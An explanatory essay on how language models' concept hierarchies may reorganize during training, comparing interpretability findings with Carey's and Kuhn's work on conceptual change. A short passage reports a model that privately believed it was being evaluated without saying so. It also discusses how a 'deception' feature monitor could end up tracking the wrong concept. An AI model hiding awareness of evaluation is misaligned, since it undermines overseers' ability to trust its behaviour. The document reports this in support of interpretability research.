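# How a model's concept hierarchy reorganizes during training and scaling

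## What it means for a model's concepts to be reorganized

Concept reorganization is a change in the relationships among concepts that a person, theory or neural network already has. A child who stops classifying whales as fish has reorganized her concepts, while one who learns that whales sing has only added a fact. Psychologists have long debated whether children's concepts go through real restructuring, and historians of science have debated the same question about scientific revolutions. Researchers can now ask it about language models too, because they can examine a model's internals at many points during training.

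Here, a concept is whatever lets a mind or model treat different things as the same kind and draw inferences from that. Someone who has the concept "dog", for example, expects an unfamiliar breed to bark. A concept hierarchy is the arrangement of broader concepts containing narrower ones, as "animal" contains "dog" and "dog" contains "poodle". The hierarchy is one part of an ontology, the whole set of kinds and relations with which a person, theory or model describes the world.

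### Training, checkpoints and scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. In each training step, a program measures the model's prediction error on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Any concepts the model has develop over many thousands of these steps, rather than being programmed in by people.

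A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Later checkpoints in a training run develop from earlier ones, so a concept in one checkpoint can turn into something else in the next. Scale means the size of a model, its training data and its training computation. Models of different scales are separate networks, so reorganization "with scale" refers to differences between them rather than a process in which the small model's concepts became the large model's.

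Much of the work on both comparisons uses *Pythia* (2023), a suite of language models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens and the whole run about 300 billion, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses Pythia along with other families that have public checkpoints, namely OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360. But models with open weights, data and training code are becoming rarer as costs grow, and they are less capable than other downloadable models, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on one such model. Public evidence about how models change during training therefore comes mostly from models much weaker than the strongest ones.

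### Features, firing patterns and directions

A network turns each input token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to make its prediction. A feature is a pattern in these activations that responds to one recognizable kind of input, such as text about dogs. Two properties of a feature matter in what follows: its firing pattern and its direction. The firing pattern is the set of inputs on which the feature is active, and how strongly it is active on each. A list of 1,000 activations can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the feature's direction is the direction in which that point moves when the feature fires.

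A feature's firing pattern is a better guide than its direction to which concept it stands for, because the pattern shows which inputs the network treats as the same kind. A network could move its "dog" signal to a new direction and still group the same animals together, if the later parts of the network adjusted to match.

Researchers disagree about where to look for features. Early researchers looked at single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, but many gave up on them because one neuron often responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The field turned to directions spread over many neurons. Recent work has partly reopened the question. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have one function, or one that far outweighs the rest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,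 Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Most studies of change during training predate these results and rely on the tools described below.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a human-named concept from a model's activations. For the concept "animal", they collect activations from passages that do and do not concern animals, then train the probe to tell the two apart. They can repeat this at every checkpoint to see when the concept becomes readable. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this method. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe can also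 compute the concept from other information in the activations, even if the model never organized that information around the concept.

A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of human concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature fires on the current token, and *b* is a constant. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the *f* values to zero for any given token. A person or another model then reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and names the feature.

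A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints or models at once, so that they share one list of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to compare the layers of a network and to compare one model with another. When a crosscoder is trained on checkpoints, every *d* and the constant *b* in the sum above depend on the checkpoint, while the *f* values are common to all of them. Training shrinks a feature's *d* to nearly zero at any checkpoint where the feature plays no part, so the length of *d* indicates the feature's strength over time.

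A crosscoder counts a feature as the same across checkpoints if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints and found that most features change direction at about step 1,000, with the directions before and after nearly at right angles. The crosscoder still treats these as the same features. But because it uses the same *f* values for every checkpoint, if the set of inputs a concept covers changes during training, the concept has to appear as one feature fading while another grows, rather than as one feature with a changing firing pattern.

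### How to read a hierarchy from firing patterns

Suppose that in a sample of text a feature labelled "animal" fires on 1,000 tokens, a feature labelled "dog" fires on 100, and both fire on 95. The five tokens where only "dog" fires might come from phrases such as "hot dog". "Animal" fires on 95% of the tokens where "dog" fires, but "dog" fires on only 9.5% of the tokens where "animal" fires. This asymmetry makes "animal" the parent and "dog" the child. If both percentages were high, the features would be near-duplicates, and if both were low, neither would contain the other.

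Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this measure activation coverage:

coverage = tokens on which both fire ÷ tokens on which the child fires

Researchers accept two features as parent and child when coverage passes a threshold they choose. Cao and colleagues show that this test can produce false parents. One feature in their study fired on 20% of all tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it "contained" most other features because it fired so often. Another fired on words of time such as "today" and "morning", but it passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, which rules out both false parents. A hierarchy based on coverage alone is best treated as a list of candidate parent-child pairs.

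Other evidence does not rest on nested firing. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear map leads from a child concept to its parent, a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding. Given the prompt "Osaka is part of", the map should carry the model's activations for "Osaka" to those for "Japan". They fitted separate maps for each level of the hierarchy in five domains (locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics) and in four language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then tested the maps on held-out branches, for instance fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

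The maps picked the right parent in roughly 50% to 98% of cases, depending on model and domain. They worked best in subspaces of 150 to 250 dimensions, compared with the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions of the models' full activations. Each domain largely had its own subspace, though the hierarchies inside them had similar shapes. Sakata and colleagues also subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activations for "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. For organisms, this kind of edit worked 65% of the time in the smallest model and 12% in the largest, Qwen3 14B, so a relation that is easy to read out may still have little effect on the model's predictions.

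For "dolphin", the maps for Llama 3.1 8B correctly returned cetaceans but then placed cetaceans under fish. The test set included only relations that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so the error probably lies in the readout rather than in the model's knowledge. The study covers finished models and leaves the question of how these structures emerge during training to later work.

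### Four kinds of change in one small tree

Here is a hierarchy that a model might have at an early checkpoint. It is invented, and wrong in places on purpose.

```
living thing
├── animal
│   ├── fish: salmon, whale
│   ├── mammal: cow, dog (wolves included)
│   └── insect: caterpillar, butterfly
└── plant
    ├── oak
    └── rose
```

Further training could alter it in four ways.

| Change | In the tree | In the firing patterns | Reorganization? |
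|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | "Beetle" joins the insects | A new feature nests inside "insect"; the older features keep their patterns | No |
| Differentiation | "Dog" splits into "dog" and "wolf" | One feature gives way to two that seldom fire together | Yes |
| Coalescence | "Caterpillar" and "butterfly" merge into one creature with two stages of life | Two features give way to one that fires wherever either did | Yes |
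| Reclassification | "Whale" moves from fish to mammal | "Whale" fires on the same tokens as before, but "mammal" now fires there too and "fish" no longer does | Yes |

Enrichment includes new facts as well as new concepts. A model could add ten thousand species to this tree without reorganizing it, as long as the existing branches stayed where they were.

Reclassification is easy to miss because the concept that moves may look unchanged when examined alone. The move is visible only in its overlap with other concepts. For example, "whale" might fire on the same 40 tokens at both checkpoints, while "fish" fires on 38 of them at the first checkpoint and one at the second, and "mammal" fires on one at the first and 38 at the second.

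Enrichment and differentiation are the hardest changes to tell apart. Enrichment adds a concept and leaves the old one in place, as when a "poodle" feature appears beneath a "dog" feature that still fires for every dog. In differentiation, new concepts replace the old one, as when a feature that lumped dogs with wolves disappears and two separate features take its place. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes something like this in image models whose sizes differ by a factor of 300. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has many neurons for specific cars. Because these are separate networks, this is differentiation only in the looser sense that applies to scale.

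The speed of a change doesn't affect whether it counts as reorganization. If a model moves "whale" from fish to mammal, it has reclassified the concept whether the move takes 500 steps or 50,000. A change of direction alone, like the one at step 1,000 in Pythia, doesn't count because it leaves every branch of the tree in place.

### Why the labels matter

People who inspect a model work with labels, which may be the name of a probe, the description of a feature, or text that a second model writes about the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this kind of text to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that a model's outputs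 and written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, which makes inspecting activations directly more urgent.

A label attached to a feature at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next. If the feature's direction has rotated but the concept is intact, an old probe measures the wrong direction, and retraining it fixes the problem. Reorganization is more harmful because the concepts themselves change. Suppose a feature named "deception" at first fires on both lies and harmless fiction, and later training splits it in two. A monitor that keeps the old name on whichever half most resembles the original might end up tracking fiction instead of lies. Retraining would not settle what the old label should now refer to, and in some cases the new concepts may not translate readily into the old ones.

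How often a model's concepts are reorganized depends on what kind of change training and scaling cause, and there are four views on this. The first is that concepts are sometimes rebuilt, as they arguably are in children and in scientific revolutions, so that a few later concepts cannot be defined in the earlier terms (local incommensurability). The second is that gradual learning alone produces everything that looks like rebuilding. The third is that early concepts persist underneath the later ones rather than being replaced. The fourth and most sceptical view is that the apparent change comes from the measuring tools, since a sparse autoencoder trained twice on the same activations can return different features.

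## The view that concepts are rebuilt: children and scientists

Susan Carey, a psychologist who compares children's ideas about nature with episodes in the history of science, makes the most detailed case that learners rebuild their concepts. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) describes a four-year-old who agreed that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows, but denied that worms have baby worms. After long thought, he said that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures and need looking after, whereas a small worm can do whatever a big one can.

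An adult could explain this as a mistaken belief about worms. Carey takes it as a sign that the boy has a different concept of a baby from the adult's, based on helplessness rather than reproduction. Much of the debate over whether concepts are rebuilt is about which of these explanations is right.

### Enrichment and conceptual change

Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, contrast enrichment with conceptual change, which includes four kinds of change. One concept may split into several (differentiation), or several may merge into one (coalescence). A concept's basic structure may change, as when Newton reanalysed weight as a relation between bodies rather than a property of one body, as earlier thinkers had assumed. A concept's core may also change, so that a property once thought essential is seen as a consequence of something more fundamental.

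Johnson and Carey accept that there are intermediate cases and that conceptual change takes years. Their opponents, whom they call accretionists, agree that children have theories about living things but hold that these theories grow only by enrichment, with the most basic categories in place from the start.

### Phlogiston and local incommensurability

Carey takes her account of local incommensurability from the later work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who traced it to clusters of terms that people must learn together. Kuhn's example is phlogiston chemistry.

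Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains phlogiston, a "principle" that it gives off as it burns. They reasoned that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. When Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, he called it dephlogisticated air, since air without phlogiston could absorb the most. Modern chemists instead describe burning as fuel combining with oxygen from the air.

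Priestley's writings are hard to put into modern terms. "The principle given off during combustion" refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen in some passages and to oxygen-enriched air in others, so the translator has to use different words in different places. Carey, following Kuhn, points out that the result no longer makes sense as a whole. Priestley used one word because he thought all dephlogisticated substances shared an essential property, and the translation loses that belief. The translator could instead keep "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" and explain them in a preface. But these words depend on one another for their meaning, so the preface would have to teach readers Priestley's language.

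The difficulty affects only part of the vocabulary, and a modern reader can use the shared terms to work out what Priestley was talking about. Carey rejects the more radical view of Kuhn's contemporary Paul Feyerabend, who held that a change of theory changes the meaning of every term.

A second historical case is a single concept that was later split into heat and temperature. Heat adds up, so two cups of water hold twice the heat of one, but mixing a cup at 80°F with a cup at 100°F gives water at 90°F, not 180°F. Wiser and Carey studied the writings of the seventeenth-century Academy of Florence, whose members were the first to use thermometers systematically. The Florentines had a single concept, "degree of heat", that sometimes meant heat and sometimes temperature, and they never asked how the two were related. Joseph Black distinguished them in the eighteenth century, and no later theory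 has used the combined concept.

Historians could easily mistake two other conditions for a fused concept. A person might lack one of the two concepts, or might have both and wrongly believe that the quantities they describe always rise and fall together. To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to look at how the person uses the concept across many tasks.

### Weight and density

Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, studied 78 children aged three to nine. They first tested whether young children confuse weight with size, as the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had suggested. The children predicted which cubes would fit into a box and which would crush a foam-rubber bridge. They made 11 errors in 624 predictions in the box task. They made more in the bridge task, but confusion with size did not explain these errors, because the error rate was 10% when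 size and weight conflicted and 14% when they agreed. Even three-year-olds had separate concepts of size and weight.

Density gave a different result. Smith and colleagues used "density" to mean only "heavy for its size", so the children did not have to measure or calculate anything. They learned that steel is heavier than aluminium of the same size, then sorted ten pieces of metal, all covered in yellow paper, into a steel family and an aluminium family. The two smallest steel pieces weighed 72 and 148 grams, and the two largest aluminium pieces weighed 263 and 300 grams. A child who sorted by weight alone would get some or all of these four pieces wrong, and they accounted for 85% of the errors.

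| Age | Sorted by heaviness for size | Mixed the two | Sorted by weight alone | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The children in the "mixed" column matter most for the argument. They judged some pieces by heaviness for size and others by plain heaviness, apparently without noticing the difference. From three density tasks combined, Smith and colleagues judged that 83% of the five-year-olds and 75% of the six- to seven-year-olds had a single weight/density concept, while about two-thirds of the eight- to nine-year-olds had two separate ones. Eleven children also showed the reverse confusion, letting density affect their judgements of plain weight, and eight of them were among those classed as having the single concept.

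Ideas about matter changed over the same years. In interviews with some of the same children, 75% of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, while 75% of the eight- to nine-year-olds said that it weighs a tiny bit. The children also watched equal-sized blocks of clay and playdough being repeatedly halved. Half of the oldest children, but none of the four-year-olds, said the clay would always weigh more, however small the pieces became. The younger children understood weight as something one feels, while the older ones were coming to see it as a property of all matter.

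The ages are approximate. When TERC, an education research organization, asked young third graders about a piece of clay too small to see, only 7% said it would both take up space and have weight.

The study is also limited because it compared different children at each age, with only 12 in each of the two oldest groups. Children who mixed weight and heaviness for size did better on a difficult piece when they had recently handled a piece of similar size in the other metal. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that these children were judging heaviness for size at those moments, because the children who sorted by weight alone got no such benefit. But children who were slowly mastering a difficult comparison might show much the same pattern. The Styrofoam answers are harder to explain this way, since they require no comparison.

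### Animals, plants and living things

In her other main case, Carey says that preschool children think of animals as things that act, and explain what animals do by their wants and beliefs, as they would with people. They see plants as inactive, more like rocks, and treat the idea of a plant eating or having babies as nonsense. By age 10, according to Carey, children have merged animals and plants into a new category, "living thing", which had no place in their earlier thinking. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000), Carey lowers the age to about 7 or 8 in light of later research.

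During the same years, the child's idea of "not alive" splits. When asked for examples of things that are not alive, preschoolers name George Washington, their grandfather, monsters and fairies, but not tables and chairs. When asked whether particular things are alive, many say yes to the sun, cars or the wind. Carey concludes that their "not alive" covers dead, imaginary and absent things as well as inanimate ones. Her daughter, at about three and a half, found it funny that you can see statues even though they aren't alive, when Grandpa was dead and you couldn't see him.

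In a 1940 study, researchers asked children whether things such as cars were "alive or dead" instead of the usual "alive or not alive". The first question makes no sense to an adult when it is about a car, but the children answered both questions the same way.

Johnson and Carey looked for people in whom enrichment had occurred without conceptual change. They studied ten people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually brings mild to moderate intellectual disability but relatively good vocabulary and memory for facts. One set of tasks tested general knowledge of animals, such as naming them and saying which have certain body parts. The other tested ideas that, on Carey's account, require conceptual change: life, death, people as one animal among many, and the principle that an animal's origins determine its species.

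The participants had an average verbal mental age of about eleven and a half. They did as well as children with a similar mental age on the first set, but only as well as six-year-olds on the second. Johnson and Carey also describe a 21-year-old woman with the syndrome who had read several vampire novels. When asked why vampires bite people, she thought for a long time and suggested that they have "an inordinate fondness for necks".

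If biological knowledge grew only by enrichment, as accretionists say, the two scores should have been similar. But the sample was only ten people, and the second set of ideas might need more abstract reasoning, even though Johnson and Carey matched the demands of the tasks. The result is good evidence that someone can learn facts about animals without gaining a biological understanding of them, but weaker evidence that the early concepts cannot be defined in adult terms.

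### How a learner can reach a concept she cannot yet state

Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone could learn a genuinely new concept. If learning means testing hypotheses against evidence, the learner must already have the concept to state the hypothesis. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that nearly all our simple concepts must be innate. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey answers with a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first picks up a set of words or symbols that are related to one another but have little further meaning. She then gives them meaning by using them to model things she already partly understands.

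Counting is Carey's clearest example. Two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four", but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Shortly afterwards they learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". They can then notice that each next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it. They conclude that this holds for every number word, including those for sets too large to take in at a glance.

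Smith designed a school course that does something similar for density. Pupils start with the formula *density = weight ÷ volume*, which they cannot yet fully understand because they do not separate density from weight. They then study pictures of dots in boxes. Twelve dots spread over three boxes make four dots per box, while twelve spread over six make two. When the pupils let dots stand for weight and boxes for volume, they can see how two objects of equal weight could differ in density. They also consider how a grain of rice can weigh nothing when 50 grains together weigh something.

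Carey separates two results of bootstrapping. In the counting case, the child can express things she could not express before, such as exactly ten. In the density case, the new system is also incommensurable with the old one, because the old system's fused concept makes no sense in the new one. Only the second result counts as reorganization here, since a learner can gain expressive power without changing her earlier concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2011) add that people can acquire new basic concepts without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping is not a single process. Finding a new concept in a learner therefore does not show how the learner acquired it.

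In *Science and Core Knowledge*, Carey and Spelke (1996) argue that people have a few core systems for objects, agents, number and space, which they enrich throughout life but never revise. Children rebuild only the theories that they construct later. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that even infants construct and revise theories as scientists do, and counts their growing ability to search for hidden objects as an example. Carey and Spelke disagree, citing evidence that infants of two and a half months already expect objects to go on existing out of sight. They suggest that older infants fail to find hidden objects because they cannot yet control their actions well.

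### Changes in the shape of a hierarchy

In his late essays, Kuhn described a scientific theory as resting on a taxonomy, a structured set of kinds. He proposed that two kinds in a taxonomy cannot share members unless one contains the other. Nothing is both a dog and a cat, though every dog is a mammal. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. The old and modern kinds "planet" share Mars and Jupiter, but each has members the other lacks, so the old kind cannot be a branch of the modern taxonomy. A historian can learn both taxonomies and switch between them, but cannot combine them into one.

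In his 1992 book *Conceptual Revolutions*, the philosopher Paul Thagard ranked conceptual changes in nine grades, from small to large. The lowest grades are additions, such as a new example of a whale, a new fact about whales or a new kind of whale. Towards the top, a distinction disappears and part of the hierarchy collapses. The next grade is branch jumping, in which a concept moves to another part of the tree, as the Earth did when Copernicus made it a planet. The highest is tree switching, a change in the principle of classification itself. Darwin's theory involved both branch jumping and tree switching. It moved humans in among the animals, and it made common descent the basis for classifying species, where earlier naturalists had relied mainly on similarity.

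Anyone who looks for reorganization only in the branches of a hierarchy could miss tree switching. Naturalists could accept common descent and still keep most of their familiar groups, because descent explained why members of those groups resembled one another. But the reason for grouping them changed, and so did the conclusions that naturalists could draw. A hierarchy reconstructed from the firing patterns of a model's features could likewise look almost the same before and after such a change.

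The psychologist Micheline Chi focuses on how concepts move between the most basic categories, such as substances, processes and mental states. Many students treat electric current as a substance that a battery stores and a bulb uses up. Chi argues that correcting these beliefs one at a time does little good because they all follow from classifying current as a substance. The student has to reclassify it as a process. This change near the top of the hierarchy can have large effects even when the student already has both categories. Chi's claim is weaker than Carey's, since a student who simply moves a concept may still be able to express her old beliefs in her new terms.

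### A theory as a programming language

One problem with all these accounts is that nobody has said exactly what a child's theory is. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating it as a small programming language for reasoning about one subject. A thought about a particular situation is then a program in that language, and theory change is a change in the language.

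Chandra and colleagues use the example of a false-belief test. An experimenter shows a child a candy box with a pencil inside, then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. Three-year-olds usually say a pencil. Chandra and colleagues start with *memo*, a real programming language for modelling how people reason about one another, which has commands such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". They imagine a version for three-year-olds that lacks "thinks". Without that command, nobody can write a program in which the friend has a false belief. The closest available program uses "knows", and it predicts that the friend will expect a pencil, as three-year-olds usually do. The example assumes that three-year-olds fail because they cannot represent false beliefs, which some psychologists dispute.

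The proposal makes one of Carey's questions much more precise: does everything written in the old language still run in the new one? In this case it does, because the adult language only adds to the child's. The child gains expressive power, but by the definitions used here her concepts have been enriched, not reorganized. Chandra and colleagues compare an incommensurable change to the release of Python 3, whose designers rebuilt its handling of text and broke compatibility with Python 2. Programmers kept using both versions for twelve years. The comparison is useful, but Chandra and colleagues have not yet built a pair of incompatible languages that matches a real change in children's thinking. They suggest that a child might weigh candidate languages by how well each predicts what people do, but they have not worked out that learning process in detail.

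### Objections and replies

Scholars disagree about whether concepts are rebuilt and how often. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, her reply to comments on her book, Carey (2011) notes that some commentators doubted that conceptual discontinuities exist, while others thought them much more common than she had claimed.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* raises the most general objection. It questions whether the idea of an untranslatable scheme makes sense. Kuhn describes the supposedly untranslatable ideas of earlier scientists in modern English, which suggests that they can be translated. If we could not translate what someone said, we would have no good reason to think that it expressed different concepts, or any concepts at all. Davidson adds that we can interpret people only by assuming that they agree with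 us about most things, and that where they seem to differ, nothing settles whether they have different concepts or only different beliefs.

Carey and Kuhn reply that describing a scheme is different from translating it. The historian can learn the old language and teach it to her readers because it shares so much with their own. This seems right, and it answers the charge that local incommensurability is incoherent. But once readers have learned the old terms, they can say what Priestley said, so the incommensurability holds between the two vocabularies as they originally were and does not limit what anyone can come to understand. The reply also does not answer Davidson's last point, because it does not tell us how to separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

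Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, uses that point to challenge Carey's own evidence. He thinks the boy who denied that worms have babies had the adult concept of a baby but some false beliefs about babies. When a child says that the sun is alive, she may mean what adults mean by "active". Only the child's "dead" might need a newly invented word to translate it, and that would be one untranslatable concept among shared ones, rather than a cluster of them. Khalidi also argues that if adult and child had different concepts of a baby, they could not really disagree about whether worms have babies.

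This works well for "baby" but less well for "alive". If "alive" just meant "active", tables and chairs should be among the first things children call not alive, and they are not. "Alive" and "dead" therefore seem to need explaining together, which is the beginning of a cluster. The fused weight/density concept is a better case for Carey, since no adult concept corresponds to it. But Carey admits she knows of no word in children's speech that, like "phlogiston", has no counterpart in the adult language. At most, the evidence supports incommensurability in a few small groups of concepts.

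Andrea diSessa and Bruce Sherin doubt that there is an old theory to overturn. *What changes in conceptual change?* (1998) argues that researchers have been too vague about what a concept is to say what happens when one changes. In diSessa's related work, untrained ideas about physics consist of many small, loosely connected intuitions, such as "more effort gives more result". Different situations bring out different intuitions, so a learner's answers can be inconsistent and need not come from a theory. Learning physics then means organizing and refining these intuitions rather than discarding them.

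Carey replies that children are often highly consistent. She reports that a child who understands only "one" and "two" in one number task shows the same limit in every other, even when the tasks make quite different demands. This is strong evidence for a coherent early system of number words. She reports similar consistency in children's ideas about matter, weight and density, but the sorting results are less clear. Many children in the sorting task switched between weight and density from one piece of metal to the next. A fused concept and a loose collection of intuitions could each produce that pattern, so diSessa and Sherin's objection remains serious for density.

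### What would show reorganization in any learner

These arguments suggest four signs of reorganization in a child or a neural network. The signs can show that reorganization happened, but not what caused it. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, explain much of the same child data by gradual learning.

- Several related concepts change together. Children revise "weight", "density" and "matter" over the same few years. In a network, a group of related features would change their overlaps at around the same checkpoints while other features stayed as they were.
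- The old concept has no definition in the new terms. This is the hardest mark to establish. Saying "either weight or density" recovers the range of things the child was thinking about, but not why she treated them as one.
- Characteristic errors appear and later vanish. They should be most common where the later concepts conflict, as with the heavy pieces of aluminium. Their disappearance does not prove that the old concept is gone, as Andrew Shtulman's studies of adults suggest.
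- The learner draws different inferences. A child who has put plants among the living things should start to expect them to feed, reproduce and die. After a change like Darwin's, in which most groups stay where they were, this may be the only mark that anyone can see.

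## The case that networks learn in distinct stages

The best evidence that neural networks reorganize what they have learned comes from studies that follow a network through training and find that it changes methods. Sometimes the change is quick, and in the clearest case the network also drops the old method. A new method does not necessarily involve new concepts.

### From memorized sums to a method

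In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

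Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into a set of angles, like positions of a clock hand, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at five frequencies. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, and the network scores each candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by computing

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

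This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency is not enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as well. At frequency 14, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. When the network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, the correct answer has clearly the highest total. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its error rose sharply, while removing other frequencies did not raise it.

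Because they knew the method, they could track it separately from memorization. At each point in training, they measured the error using only the five frequencies (restricted loss), which shows how well the method works alone. They also measured the error on the training sums with those frequencies removed (excluded loss), which shows how much the network can still do from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened to the error |
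|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Error on training sums fell, even without the five frequencies; error on unseen sums stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Error without the five frequencies rose, and error using only those frequencies began to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Error on unseen sums dropped sharply, and the weights shrank |

The switch from memorizing answers to calculating them seems to depend on weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out one computation. Once the calculating circuit works, the weights that store memorized answers no longer reduce the error, so weight decay removes them. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never grokked.

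In grokking, the error on unseen sums falls steeply as accuracy rises, so the jump does not come only from the choice of metric, as some apparent jumps in ability do. But the circuit that calculates the sums had been growing for about 8,000 epochs before the error fell. Nanda and colleagues therefore describe grokking as the gradual strengthening of one mechanism followed by the removal of another.

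It is less clear why training arrives at this method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes it to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies happen to start with an advantage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work identified the final circuit but did not fully explain why training produces it.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

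Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with information about the token before it. The induction head uses these marks to find the token that came after the earlier "Mrs".

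Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. This window would fall between about steps 1,200 and 2,400 at Pythia's batch size, soon after the turning point near step 1,000.

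The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the models' overall error curve. It also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted another "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. One-layer models normally develop neither. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could act as an induction head, one-layer models learned from context too, and deeper models did so earlier in training than they had without the change. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and for some of them it rests on 15 checkpoints. The formation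 of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could also both result from a third change, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers.

### An explanation from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a reason why networks might learn in stages. Much of the work applying it to neural networks comes from the research organization Timaeus and the University of Melbourne. The theory builds on the fact that a network's weights can often change in many ways without making its performance worse.

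Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure of this freedom. Suppose that training has reached weights with a lower loss (prediction error) than any others nearby. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε becomes small, the volume shrinks according to

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Two networks with a single weight *w* show how it works:

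- If the loss is *w*², it stays within ε as long as *w* lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is *w*⁴, *w* can lie anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

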